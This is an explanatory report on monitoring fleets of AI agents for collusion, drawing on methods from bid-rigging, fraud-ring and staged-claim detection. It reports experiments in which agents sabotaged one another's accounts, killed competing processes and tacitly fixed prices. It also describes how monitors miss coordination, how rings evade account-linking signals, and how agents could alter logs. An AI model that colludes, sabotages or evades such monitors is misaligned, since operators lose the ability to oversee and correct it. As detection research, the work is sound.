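# Detecting Coordinated Misbehaviour Across Fleets of AI Agents

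## What fleet monitors look for and how they are judged

Organisations that run many AI agents need a way to notice when several of them act together towards an end that nobody approved. An agent here is an AI model that runs with tools and a task and can take actions over many steps. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions and working memory. A fleet is many agents deployed at the same time, whether by one operator or by several on shared systems. A fleet monitor is a program or procedure that compares the records of those agents with one another. Investigators of rigged tenders, payment fraud and staged car crashes have done similar work for decades, and their methods are the obvious ones to borrow.

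In an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January, the coding company Cursor set a fleet of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on one codebase for close to a week. Planner agents explored the code and wrote tasks, worker agents each took a task and submitted the finished change, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Together they wrote over a million lines of code. A later version of the system ran many thousands of agents, according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*. Most firms run nothing close to this scale. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups for the Australian government, and found that organisations rarely connect their agents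 to one another on purpose. The agents may still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

Several hundred coding agents may download the software libraries they need from the same internal machine, called a package server. If one agent can write a file to that server and another can read it, the two have a channel, even if their tasks are unrelated and the operator never opened one between them. OpenAI learned this from the incident described in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Reid and colleagues therefore count any medium through which one agent affects another as a link between them, whether it is a shared file system or a direct message.

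### Collusion and its lookalikes

Collusion is coordination among agents toward an end that the people responsible for them did not approve. Economists and lawyers usually define it more narrowly. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, give the usual definition as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms by several actors, who gain by it at the expense of others. Most classic cases are also secret and deliberate. Intent is hard to establish in software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note the difficulty of ascribing any intent to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and use "unwanted cooperation between AI systems" instead. A definition based on approval is practical because an operator can apply it without first deciding whether the agents intended to collude.

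Hammond and colleagues list three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot fit their actions together. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles, after one had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have had by cooperating. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and each at first unaware of the others. They disabled one another's accounts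 and wrote scripts that killed competing processes. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where somebody wanted them to compete or to keep apart.

Coordination between agents is often welcome. Anthropic also gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A monitor that raised an alarm at every message between agents would have raised many here, all of them false, because the agents were doing what they had been asked to do. OpenAI makes the same point about its own systems, where only some agents are allowed to talk to each other.

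It is not always so easy to tell whether coordination is approved. In the experiment with the rewritten program, nearly all the runs with one of Anthropic's newer models ended in a truce, and in many of those runs the agents removed their hostile code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. Nobody had approved that coordination beforehand, but few operators would want a monitor to break it up. The people who deployed the agents have to judge whether the coordination a monitor reports was appropriate. Idowu and colleagues list the line between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion among the field's open problems.

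Tacit collusion arises when agents react to each other's actions without any agreement or message, so a monitor that only reads messages would miss it. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price, each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. Similar collusion may already have happened outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where adopting adaptive pricing software raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. They read the rise as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, though this is an inference from prices.

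Correlated failure looks like coordination from outside, but the agents misbehave alike because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. Anthropic once started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", which did no harm. In another experiment, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity all submitted requests at a very high rate. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An investigator who saw only the flood of requests might suspect a coordinated attack. The difference affects how the operator should respond, because closing a communication channel may stop colluding agents but will not fix a flaw they all share.

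### Why one agent's record is not enough

In the pricing game, an agent that lists a product at a certain price has done nothing odd, and its record looks normal when read alone. The matching prices become apparent only when someone compares the sellers. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes the danger of secret collusion in the same way, noting that every message can look fine and only the overall pattern reveals the collusion. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that monitors of single agents also miss harmful work that several agents have divided among themselves.

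Making each agent safer is not enough to close the gap. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack the properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has alone. Reid and colleagues therefore argue for governing the system of interacting agents, because some failures have no single faulty agent.

However, reading records together is much more work than reading them one at a time. A fleet of 300 agents produces 300 individual records, but these form 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. Nobody can examine all of these combinations by hand, and some records will look alike by chance.

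### Three older fields

Bid rigging occurs when companies that should compete for a contract conspire to raise the price or lower the quality of what the buyer gets (OECD, 2025). Conspirators often submit cover bids, which are meant to lose, so that the auction looks competitive. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) notes that they also need a way to check that the others keep to the agreement and to punish those who do not. In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten construction firms nearly £60 million for rigging bids for demolition and asbestos removal, according to the trade site PYMNTS. Competition authorities do most of the work of detecting bid rigging, with help from procurement bodies, auditors and the police. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) names Spain, Portugal, Brazil and Korea among the countries that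 now search bid data for suspicious patterns, and the CMA has its own tool for this. In the United States, the Justice Department leads a Procurement Collusion Strike Force.

A payment fraud ring is a group of people who use many accounts together to steal money or hide where stolen money went. (In all these fields, "ring" means a group of people, firms, accounts or agents that commit fraud together.) Some of the accounts may be in invented names, and others may belong to "mules", people who let the ring pass money through their accounts. A single transfer between two customers is routine for a bank, so rings are more often exposed by links between accounts, such as a shared device, a shared address or a burst of activity on the same day. Banks, card networks and online payment platforms run detection teams, and banks report suspicious transactions to government financial intelligence units,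 which can combine reports from many institutions.

Staged insurance claims work on a smaller scale. A ring arranges or invents a collision, then claims for damage and injuries. The participants may include drivers, passengers, a repair garage, a clinic and a lawyer, and some of them reappear in the next claim in different roles. Each claim has plausible paperwork, so a claims handler who reviews one file at a time has little reason to refuse it. Insurers employ special investigation units to compare files, and industry bodies such as the National Insurance Crime Bureau in the United States and the Insurance Fraud Bureau in Britain look for links between claims made to different insurers.

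All three kinds of offender try to keep their cooperation secret, deal with one another repeatedly, and leave traces in records that sit in different places. These scattered records are often the main limit on detection. The CMA says that nobody routinely collects British public-sector bid data in a consistent, central and shareable form. A bank sees its own accounts, an insurer its own claims, and an operator its own agents. Reid and colleagues warn that once agents deal with other organisations' agents, some failures move beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

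The comparison with cartels is weaker when it comes to repeated contact. A cartel holds together because its members expect to meet again. A firm that undercuts the agreed price wins one contract but risks its share of later ones. Idowu and colleagues therefore list repeated contact, mutual observation and credible punishment among the conditions that favour collusion. An agent instance may exist only for the length of its task, and the fear of dismissal or a lawsuit does not apply to it. Copies of one model may also coordinate without any threat of punishment. So a test that looks for the punishment of cheats, which makes sense for a cartel, could miss collusion in a fleet of agents.

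The other differences come from the fact that agents are software. Operators can copy them, which spreads any flaw through the whole fleet. Copying also weakens sanctions, because a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered one at almost no cost. Operators can pause agents in the middle of a task, whereas cartel investigators often arrive years after the contract. They can also rerun agents under different conditions. Anthropic could remove the pricing agents' private channel and see whether the prices still moved together, whereas a competition authority can't repeat last year's auction with one bidder missing. Reruns are seldom exact, since models vary their output at random and their environment changes.

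Agents can also be inspected in ways that people cannot. A transcript monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads what agents write and do. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it works. An operator can normally read its own agents' transcripts, but it can see their activations only if it can run the model itself. It usually has neither kind of access to a competitor's agents, which puts it in much the same position as the CMA facing a construction firm.

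### Counting hits and errors

Investigators in the older fields often start with a screen, a statistical test on routine records that picks out cases to investigate but does not by itself prove wrongdoing. Idowu and colleagues describe how, in fields from electricity markets to public procurement, screens produce red flags and risk scores, and auditors then closely examine the high-scoring cases. Transcript monitors and probes fit this scheme because each gives a case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

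Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor scores 1,000 groups of agents, and that 100 of the groups have colluded.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty groups | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent groups | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are guilty (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of guilty cases that raise an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%). Although the false-positive rate in this table is 5%, 36% of the alarms are wrong, and the share of wrong alarms rises as guilty cases become rarer.

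Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall too, so each number is hard to interpret without the other. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold so that at most 1% of innocent episodes raise an alarm, then report recall at that threshold. In the table, that limit would allow 9 false alarms instead of 45, and recall would stay at 80% or fall.

Many papers instead report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 90,000 possible pairs of one guilty and one innocent group, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the guilty group scores higher in 81,000 of them (ties count as half). A monitor with this AUROC can still be useless. Suppose 90 of the innocent groups, perhaps those with the most approved teamwork, score above every guilty group, and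 the other 810 score below every guilty group. The AUROC is exactly 0.9, but any threshold low enough to catch one guilty group also flags those 90 innocent groups, so at a false-alarm budget of 1% the monitor catches nothing.

All these figures depend on whether the tester counts an agent, a pair of agents or a whole conversation as a case, and whether a guilty case is any attempt to collude or only a successful one. The choice of innocent cases matters at least as much. Mohsin and Rahman include groups whose members coordinate honestly over a private channel, because if no innocent group has such a channel, a monitor can score well just by detecting private talk.

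Recall is the hardest figure to measure outside a laboratory. Researchers who plant colluders in an experiment can count how many the monitor missed, but a competition authority knows only about the cartels that have been caught. A screen that flags 80% of convicted cartels may therefore flag far fewer of those that hid better.

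## Keeping records that show which agents belong together

A screen can only compare recorded data, which in British procurement is mostly the winning bids. Public buyers publish their awards on a central platform, but nobody collects the losing bids centrally, and according to the CMA, individual buyers do not always keep them in a form that is easy to extract.

The demolition cartel that the CMA fined in 2023 shows what is lost when records list only the winners. One firm sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to bid 8% to 10% higher, and gave another rival similar instructions to bid 10% to 12% higher. With all the bids, an analyst could see that the losing prices exceeded the winner's by a steady margin and could check whether the same thing happened elsewhere. The cartel rigged 19 contracts, at sites that included a police training college, Selfridges and Oxford University,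 so each client saw only a small part of the pattern. The analyst would also have needed old records, since the conduct ran from January 2013 to June 2018.

Different tests need different records. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) lists warning signs for bid rigging, several of which can't be detected from a list of winners. For example, a buyer needs records of subcontracts to detect a winner that repeatedly subcontracts work to the firms it beat. It also needs to record which suppliers withdrew, because an unexpected withdrawal is another warning sign. The OECD warns that even well-designed screens fail on incomplete data, and reports that decentralised data impaired an earlier British screening tool.

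Some countries have made better records compulsory. The CMA's survey of them gives the following picture.

| Country | What the records include | How the competition authority gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Participating bidders, bid assessments, losing bids | Builds its own database from the national platform and individual buyers |
| Portugal | Invited bidders and competitors, prices, products or services | Has had access to the central portal since 2018 |
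| Korea | Bid details, expected and winning prices, failed bids, changes to projected prices | Connects directly to 16 procurement platforms, covering 1,042 buyers |
| Brazil | Bids, their text, and the metadata of the submitted files | Receives data from public bodies and adds public databases |

Portugal made electronic procurement mandatory in 2008, but its competition authority could not use the results until a decade later. Korea's system has been running since 2006 and has helped identify ten cases in eight years. It will soon add round-by-round bidding and links between firms. The Brazilian list is unusual because it includes file metadata, which buyers don't need to award a contract. If two supposed rivals submit documents with the same author in the file properties, that is a reason to investigate them.

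### What to record about agents

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the system rejected nearly every request, so a log of only the accepted ones would have shown an operator little activity. Refused tool calls, rejected offers and abandoned drafts are a fleet's equivalent of losing bids, and they belong in the record along with the items below.

| Record | What it shows | Test that needs it |
|---|---|---|
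| Instance and operator identity | Which running copy acted, and for whom | All comparisons between agents, and tracing links from a known suspect |
| Parent and child agents | Which agent started this one and instructed it | Separating one agent's plan from coordination between strangers |
| Task | What the agent was supposed to do, and with whom it could work | Judging whether coordination was approved; comparing agents on similar work |
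| Model version and prompt | What the agents had in common from the start | Separating collusion from correlated failure |
| Tool calls, including failures | What the agent did or tried to do | Finding groups that act in step |
| Reads and writes on shared storage | Who could have learned what from whom | Finding channels that nobody opened on purpose |
| Messages | What agents told one another | Transcript monitoring |
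| Timing | Who moved first, and who followed | Finding bursts of activity; telling leaders from followers |
| Actions considered but not taken | Which alternatives the agent turned down | Testing whether agents act independently |

A record of which agent started which is easy to overlook. If 200 worker agents in a fleet like Cursor's suddenly edit the same file, the most likely explanation is that one planner told them to. Without that record, an investigator would have to examine all 200 workers instead of starting with the planner.

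The operator has to log reads as well as writes to shared storage, because a write shows that a message may exist but doesn't identify a possible recipient. Machines' clocks also drift apart. If two clocks differ by a second and agents respond in a fraction of that time, an analyst can easily mistake the follower for the leader. A sequence number from the shared server avoids this for events that pass through it.

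The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. A procurement platform has records of losing bids because rivals submit them, but nobody submits the options an agent turned down. An operator can log the offers an agent received and declined, and the tools it had available at each step. It can also keep the agent's written reasoning, although an agent may leave out an option that influenced it or mention one it never seriously weighed. The operator could also save everything the agent had in front of it when it made a decision, then rerun that step many times and count how often it chooses differently. This takes a lot of storage, so an operator might reserve it for decisions with real consequences, such as setting a price or approving a payment.

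An agent with enough access to sabotage its rivals, as some did in Anthropic's rewriting experiment, could probably alter a log too. It is safer for the server that executes a tool call to record the call where agents have no write permission.

### Linking accounts to one operator

A company that runs its own fleet can name every instance, but companies that sell access to a model or a marketplace see only accounts, and a single operator may hold thousands.

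Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes such a case. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using it to copy its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, most of which it attributed to one laboratory, MiniMax. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which need not look odd for a business customer. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

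The company linked the accounts using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Accounts that it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. In Moonshot's case, hundreds of accounts of various types had come in by different routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The company also used the prompts as evidence. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, can be a sign of coordination.

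Each of these links can be wrong. Two accounts with the same payment card may belong to separate departments of one firm, or to customers of a reseller that pays for everyone. Many unrelated people share a network address through an office, university or mobile carrier. Synchronised activity can come from scheduled jobs that all start on the hour, or from customers returning together after an outage. Similar prompts are weak evidence if thousands of people have copied the same template or use software that sends identical instructions for every user. A careful ring can also avoid all four signals by using separate cards, renting network addresses in different places, adding random delays and having a model reword each prompt.

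Proxy services, which resell access to a model, can hide links between accounts and also make unrelated customers look connected. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Correctly linking all those accounts would have identified the reseller, but some of the people behind them would have had nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions but gives no figure for accounts linked by mistake.

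Weak links become more dangerous as the number of accounts grows. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so a signal that wrongly matches one pair in a million still produces 50 false links. These errors can also spread. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a system that merges every linked account will treat A and C as one operator although they have nothing in common. Storing each link separately, with its type and date, is better because an analyst can later remove a bad one without reworking the whole group. Two signals are stronger evidence when they have different causes. A shared card and a shared address may both come from the same reseller, in which case the second adds very little.

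### Identifiers for agents

Investigators would rely less on such inferences if each agent had its own identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance an identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration number, so that anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues added that an agent should carry proof of who authorised it and what it is allowed to do.

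Parts of such a record-keeping system already exist. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025, a service publishes an "agent card" with its provider's name and a list of its skills. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites with a cryptographic key, so a site can confirm that they come from OpenAI. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company manage its agents' identities and permissions alongside those of its staff. These systems were built mainly to control access, and they are less helpful for identifying which agents belong together. An agent card describes a service that may be running as thousands of instances, and OpenAI's signature doesn't show a website whether two requests came from the same customer.

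How much an identifier reveals depends on how it is issued. If the issuer checks only an email address, the operator of 20,000 fraudulent accounts can obtain 20,000 valid identifiers. Tying each identifier to a verified company or person would make this harder, though a ring could still recruit real people to lend their names, as payment fraud rings recruit mules. An identifier is therefore one more link to record. A missing identifier is also a weak warning sign while most honest agents have none.

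### Pooling records across organisations

Even perfect logs may be split among several companies, just as payment records are split among banks. In July 2020 five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that none of them could see alone, as its chief executive Siegers explains in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*. Together the five handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* describes a pilot in which they pooled a year of transactions for analysis. They also planned to build one shared detection model instead of five.

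A Dutch bill would have let banks pool the transactions of all their customers, except payments of less than €100 by private individuals. But the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation restricts sharing to customers who carry a higher risk and those about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they do. An official comparison of the two texts, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, shows that the European rules are broader in other respects. They let other regulated businesses take part as well as banks, and they cover ownership details and, with the financial intelligence unit's permission, suspicious transactions.

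In April 2024, the Dutch finance minister told parliament in *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2024) that the bill's provisions could not stay as they were once the European rules applied. O'Donoghue reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024) that the banks decided in July to wind TMNL down because they considered its model incompatible with the regulation.

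The restriction removes what made TMNL useful as a screen. A ring's payments may look ordinary at every bank, and if no bank regards the customers as risky, their records may never enter the pool where the pattern would be visible. There is a serious argument for the restriction, since the Dutch bill would have exposed the payments of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. By contrast, the CMA reports that a draft German law would let the cartel office screen procurement bids without prior suspicion, but those records mostly concern companies competing for public money.

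Banks in the EU can use the new sharing rules from 10 July 2027. AMLA (2026), the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, plans to consult on draft guidelines in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, a European pilot lets banks and financial intelligence units exchange information about specific cases under existing law, as the Dutch finance and justice ministers explain in *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025).

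In April 2024, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC with six large banks, which can use the platform to warn one another about customers who show signs of financial crime. Sharing was voluntary at launch and focused on three risks, including shell companies and the misuse of trade finance, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. A statute sets out when and how the banks may share information, with safeguards for confidentiality and for legitimate customers, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*.

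MAS has found the early results encouraging. Banks have identified suspicious networks, filed additional reports and closed a significant number of accounts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026), and more banks will join over the next two years. However, these results only measure what the banks did, and don't show that the customers whose accounts were closed were guilty. COSMIC also depends on at least one bank noticing something first. Mondo Visione reports that MAS is separately testing a broader approach to scams that combines data from five banks in a secure environment.

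A company that runs its whole fleet can avoid much of this difficulty because it holds all the logs. But those logs contain copies of the customers' emails, medical details and clients' trade secrets that agents handle. European privacy law requires a specific purpose for keeping personal data and forbids keeping it indefinitely, which conflicts with looking back over five years, as the demolition case required. Replacing names with consistent codes helps in part, because an analyst can then see that the same customer appears in two records without learning who it is. Two companies can compare their records in a similar way. If both run payment card numbers through the same scrambling function with the same secret key, identical numbers produce identical codes. This method finds only exact matches, such as identical card numbers or files, so it misses a prompt that somebody has reworded.

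The hardest case is a marketplace where agents from several companies meet. The marketplace can record every offer and its timing, including rejected offers, but it has no access to the agents' prompts, models or parent agents. Each company has that information only for its own agents, and may be unwilling to share it because a pricing agent's instructions can reveal its owner's whole strategy. It might work for the marketplace to keep the complete record of actions, while each company keeps its agents' internal records for an agreed period and discloses them only when an alert justifies it. Both sides would need to use the same instance identifiers, or nobody could match the two sets of records.

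Publishing all the records would be simpler but could help agents coordinate. The CMA recommends storing commercially sensitive bids securely and showing them only to the relevant authorities. Agents give another reason to restrict access, because sellers in Anthropic's pricing game aligned their prices using only the public listings. A shared log that every participant could read would give agents much more detail.

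## Testing whether bidders, or agents, act independently

Firms competing for a contract each work out their own costs and guess what their rivals will charge. Members of a cartel don't have to guess, because they agreed on the bids beforehand. Bid-rigging screens check the prices for signs of such an agreement. Many screens need only the bids and sometimes the bidders' names, so an authority can run them without alerting the firms.

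### Two measures of a single tender

The coefficient of variation shows how far the bids spread relative to their size:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids ÷ mean of all bids

Relative distance shows how far the winner stands apart from the losers:

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

Here are two invented tenders with five bids each.

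| | Tender A | Tender B |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 100, 108, 109, 109.5, 110 |
| Mean of all bids | 110 | 107.3 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 8.75 | 4.15 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 4 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 7.77 | 0.85 |
| Relative distance | 0.51 | 9.4 |

*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes a simple rule from earlier Swiss work that flags a tender as suspicious if its coefficient of variation is below 6% and its relative distance is above 1. Tender B meets both conditions and tender A meets neither.

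Cover bids tend to produce the pattern in tender B. The cartel leaves a gap above the chosen firm's bid to make sure that firm wins. In the See-Gaster region of eastern Switzerland, members of a road-building cartel generally kept their cover bids at least 2% to 3% above the chosen winner's. The losing bids also bunch together, because the losers only need to bid a plausible amount above the winner and have little reason to price the job carefully. In the canton of Ticino, where every road builder belonged to a cartel until 2005, the coefficient of variation averaged about 3.3% while the cartel lasted and 9.5% afterwards.

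Honest firms can produce the same pattern. Bids will be close together if everyone buys asphalt from the same plant and gets quotes from the same subcontractors. A published maximum price can also bunch the losing bids just below it. The gap may appear because the winner has idle machines near the site or misread the specification and bid too low. With only four losing bids, some will also fall close together by chance. A single tender like B is therefore weak evidence, so investigators look for the same firms repeating the pattern across tenders.

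### Allowing for costs

An investigator who knows something about the firms' costs can test some of these innocent explanations. Bajari and Ye (2003) proposed two such tests in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*.

To test for conditional independence, an investigator first predicts each bid from facts that all the bidders could observe, such as the size of the job, the firm's distance from the site and how much other work it has. The investigator then subtracts the prediction from the actual bid. The remainder should reflect private matters, such as the firm's own estimate of the labour it will need, and be unrelated between competitors. If two firms repeatedly bid above their predictions in the same tenders and below them in the same tenders, their bids are not independent.

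The other test is for exchangeability. In a competitive market, a firm's bid should depend on its own costs and those of its rivals, but not on who the rivals are. For example, a paving firm should bid the same against either of two competitors that are equally far from the site and equally busy. If it consistently bids higher when one of them is present, it may be colluding with that firm.

Bajari and Ye tried the tests on road-surfacing contracts in the American Midwest. Most firms passed, but two pairs, firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5, failed at least one test. The owners of all three firms had previously been sanctioned for bid rigging in that market, which supported the tests' results. Bajari and Ye then asked two experienced owners in the industry what profit margins were plausible. The margins implied by collusion were much higher than the experts thought realistic, and a model in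 which all the firms competed fitted far better. Bajari and Ye did not treat either result as proof.

Both tests need good cost data. If two firms rent equipment from the same supplier and the investigator doesn't know it, a rise in the rent will push up both bids and look like collusion. The tests can also miss real cartels. Bajari and Ye note that a clever cartel could pass both, for example by having each member work out an honest bid and then scaling all the bids up together. According to Wallimann and colleagues, the tests missed too many of the colluding pairs when Imhof applied them to the Ticino cartel.

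### Missing bids and near ties

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, developed a test that does not require cost data. For each bid they calculated the margin of victory or defeat:

margin = (own bid − lowest rival bid) ÷ reserve price

The reserve price is the most the buyer is willing to pay. A firm's margin is negative if it won and positive if it lost. If the reserve price in tender A were 125, the winner's margin would be −0.032 and the runner-up's would be 0.032.

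They plotted these margins for about 7,100 municipal auctions in Japan and 78,000 held by a national ministry. Competitive bidding should produce many narrow wins and losses, but both plots dipped around zero because few losing bids came close to the winning one.

This is suspicious because the winners were giving up money. A firm that raises its bid earns more if it wins but should win less often. If hardly any rival bids lie just above its own, it can raise its price slightly at almost no risk, and a firm that wants to maximise its profit would do so. The argument can be made exact. Let *b* be the bid, *c* the firm's cost and *D*(*b*) its chance of winning. Its expected profit is (*b* − *c*) × *D*(*b*), and at the best bid a small change makes no difference to this, which gives

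elasticity of *D* = −*b* ÷ (*b* − *c*)

The elasticity is the percentage change in the chance of winning for each 1% rise in the bid. Since costs are positive, *b* is larger than *b* − *c*, so the elasticity must be below −1, which means a 1% higher bid must reduce the chance of winning by about 1% or more. Suppose a firm wins 20% of its auctions. If it could have raised all its bids by 1% and still won 19.9%, it was not bidding competitively, because a competitive firm's share would have fallen to 19.8% or lower.

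The investigator doesn't need to know the firms' costs or what each firm knew about its rivals. *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, calls this kind of screen a safe test, meaning that competitive firms pass it almost surely, whatever their circumstances. This guarantee assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs in later ones, which may be false for a builder with only one crew. It also requires enough auctions for luck to average out. A safe test may miss many cartels, since it flags only behaviour that no competitive firm would choose.

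Chassang and colleagues also tested whether firms would have gained by bidding lower. In both sets of auctions, cutting a bid by 2% would have more than quadrupled the chance of winning, which should have appealed to competitive firms unless their profit margins were very thin. In these data, the test for lower bids tended to be more informative than the one for higher bids, and the two together revealed more than either alone.

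The researchers ruled out some harmless explanations. If firms had just been rounding their bids, the dip should have appeared at every price level, but it was much weaker among bids below 80% of the reserve price. Firms also could not easily bid low and renegotiate later, because payment for extra work was tied to the original bid. Japan's competition authority had investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the dip disappeared after the investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers that at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. Even so, Chassang and colleagues say that failing their tests does not necessarily mean firms colluded.

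*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) sets out another test, which compares firms that won auctions by a tiny margin with firms that lost by a tiny margin. Cartel members often take turns to win, so the winner tends to be a member that has had little work recently. But a competitive firm with little work may also win, because it has spare capacity and can charge less. To separate these explanations, the test relies on the fact that competing firms cannot see each other's sealed bids, so they cannot control who wins by a tenth of a percent. If the firms are competing, the narrow winners and losers should have about the same amount of work under contract and be equally likely to have held the previous contract. If the narrow winners have much less work, the firms have probably been taking turns.

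Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, in *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, applied this test to data from five places. In Indonesia, narrow winners had significantly smaller backlogs of work than narrow losers. The researchers estimate that at least about 3% of all Indonesian auctions in the data, and at least 5% of the electronic ones, were not competitive. These figures are lower bounds because the test detects only some kinds of collusion.

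The two tests suit different cartels. A cartel whose winning bids are far below its cover bids produces few near ties, so the close-bid test has little data to use, but the gap may show up as missing bids. If the cartel closes the gap to avoid this, it creates near ties that may reveal the rotation. Firms can still adapt in other ways, and Kawai and Nakabayashi found evidence that some learned to pass a screen while continuing to collude.

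### Training a model to combine screens

The simple Swiss rule can miss a cartel that does not include every bidder. Suppose an outsider bids 97 in tender B. The gap between the two lowest bids is now 3, and the standard deviation of the losing bids rises to 4.15 because the cartel's intended winner is now a loser. The relative distance falls from 9.4 to 0.72, and the tender no longer looks suspicious, although the cartel's bids have not changed.

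Wallimann and colleagues measured this effect by adding simulated outsiders to 149 rigged tenders from Ticino. The rule identified 85% of the rigged tenders with no outsiders, 48% with one, and 15% with five.

To solve this, the researchers calculated the screens for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. A tender with six bids contains 20 groups of three and 15 groups of four. Some of these will contain only cartel members, so the cartel's pattern is still visible in them. In the example above, the group 100, 108, 109 and 109.5 has a relative distance of about 10. The researchers recorded the lowest, highest, average and median value of each screen across the groups. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify tenders as rigged or not. They trained it on three quarters of the tenders and tested it on the rest, and repeated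 this 100 times with different random splits.

With five simulated outsiders, the new method classified 86% of tenders correctly, compared with 76% for a random forest that used only whole-tender screens. It was less accurate with real outsiders. The test data were 287 tenders from See-Gaster and the canton of Graubünden in which cartel members had faced competition from other firms. The best version of the method, which also took account of the contract's size and the number of bids, classified 67% to 84% of these tenders correctly. It did worst on the sample with the most outsiders, where it caught 71% of the rigged tenders but also flagged 35% of the competitive ones. One reason is that cartels react to outsiders. In See-Gaster, members sometimes agreed to compete for a contract when they expected too many other bidders.

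To identify which bidders were involved, rather than only flag suspicious tenders, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) examined groups of three firms in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*. For every three firms that had bid together in at least three tenders, they calculated the screens in each tender using only those firms' bids. They then summarised the results across tenders and trained several kinds of model to distinguish colluding groups from competing ones. The table gives the results for the model that combined several methods.

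| Data | Colluding groups | Competing groups | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, Japan | 207 | 1,793 | 93.9% |
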